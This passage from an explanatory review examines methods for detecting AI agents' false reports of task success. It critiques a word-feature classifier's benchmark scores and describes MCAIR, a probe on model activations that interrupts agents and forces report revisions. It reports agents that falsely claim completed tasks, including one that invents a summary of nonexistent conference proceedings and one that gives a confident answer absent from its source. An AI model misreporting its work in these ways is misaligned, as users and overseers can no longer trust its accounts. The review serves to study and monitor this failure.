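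The paper also reports that, when each method flags a tenth of the runs, the word-counting program catches 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge catches 13 percent. This comparison is misleading because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the program's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of those runs would catch only about a fifth of the false successes. The comparison of 0.83 with 0.64 doesn't have this problem.

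The AppWorld scores, 0.95 for the program and 0.54 for the best judge, also don't show how well either method separates false claims of success from true ones, which is what a user needs. Every AppWorld run in this comparison had failed, so the scores measure how well each method separated runs where the agent claimed success from runs where it reported failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" with equal confidence every time and scored 0.5. The program did separate the two groups, but the agent's status field already does that.

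There is a further objection to the tau2-bench result. Set phrases in the closing message determined the labels, and the program reads the same message, so it may simply have learned the phrases. "Has been" and "successfully" are in fact among its most important features. Advani offers three replies:

- Removing the 30 most important features lowered the score by only 0.001.
- A program trained on everything except the closing message scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one trained on the closing message alone.
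- False success also appears in AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on wording.

The second reply is the most persuasive because it removes the text that determined the label. The first is weaker because many related phrases remained. Its test also had runs of the same task in both the training and the test data, so the program could have learned which tasks tend to fail. The third is evidence that false success occurs, but it doesn't support the program's score on tau2-bench. A better control would compare false successes only with real successes whose closing messages contain the same phrases.

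Even if the program works as well as it seems to, it has to be trained separately for each kind of business. Its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. When an agent claims to have made a particular change, such as issuing a $686 refund, looking up the refund is surely better than judging the wording of the claim.

### Monitoring the model's internal activity

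MCAIR, the system in which Xu and colleagues use their probe, monitors the model itself while it works. It needs no external record, but it does need access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on a model that they can reach only over the internet. It works like this:

1. Before each step, MCAIR records the activity in one layer of the model's network.
2. It combines the activity from the first step, the last two or three steps and the current one. The first step matters because it reflects what the user asked for.
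3. The probe turns this into a risk between 0 and 1 that the final report will falsely claim completion.
4. If the risk exceeds 0.5, MCAIR interrupts the task and tells the agent to check its record for missing files, failed tools and undisclosed substitutes.
5. Before the user sees the final report, MCAIR checks the risk again and can have the agent revise the report up to twice.

In one run, the user asked for a summary of the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference, which don't exist. The risk was above 0.99 after the first search and fell to 0.27 when the agent reviewed its evidence. It rose again as the agent began to invent a summary. In its draft report, the agent still claimed to have saved a summary. After two revisions, the agent reported that the document was unavailable and that it had saved no summary.

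Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe on 3,210 runs by three small open models. In 1,431 runs, the agent completed a possible task. The rest were on the impossible tasks described earlier, and the agent admitted failure in 839 of them and falsely reported completion in 940.

On new tasks, the probe caught 83 to 88 percent of the false reports, and 73 to 78 percent of its alarms were correct. It did better than the best language-model judge, which rated a false report as riskier than a faithful one about 84 percent of the time. These judges did far better than the ones on tau2-bench, probably because an unreadable file leaves more obvious evidence in the transcript than a missing refund does.

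About 30 percent of the reports in this data were false. If only 5 percent were false, a smaller share of the alarms would be correct, about 29 percent for Qwen3-8B.

The corrections worked well on the impossible tasks. This table gives the percentage of runs with a false report:

| Instruction | Qwen3-8B alone | With MCAIR | Gemma3-12B alone | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up easily | 80.9 | 19.7 | 57.9 | 18.4 |
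| Neutral | 73.6 | 16.4 | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Report failures and limitations | 33.1 | 9.8 | 37.7 | 14.0 |

On average, the share of false reports fell by 40.6 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 70 percent. In a separate test with Gemma, 17.2 percent of reports were false with both kinds of correction, compared with 30.7 percent without the interruptions and 35.7 percent without the final revision.

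Xu and colleagues tested the corrections only on impossible tasks, so an agent that always reported failure would have scored perfectly. On a possible task, a false alarm might lead the agent to abandon its work or to report failure after succeeding, which would be a missed completion. They also didn't test having every agent review its record regardless of the probe's output, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the probe.

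Each model needs its own probe, and a probe may fail on tasks unlike those it was trained on. When the probe for Qwen3-8B was trained on data without web searches, it ranked runs that involved them no better than chance. A few dozen labelled examples largely fixed this.

The probe also misses some confident mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the final ingredient of a recipe in a presentation, but the presentation contained only random text. The agent answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe estimated the risk at 0.0004. A person reading the presentation would have immediately seen that the answer wasn't there.
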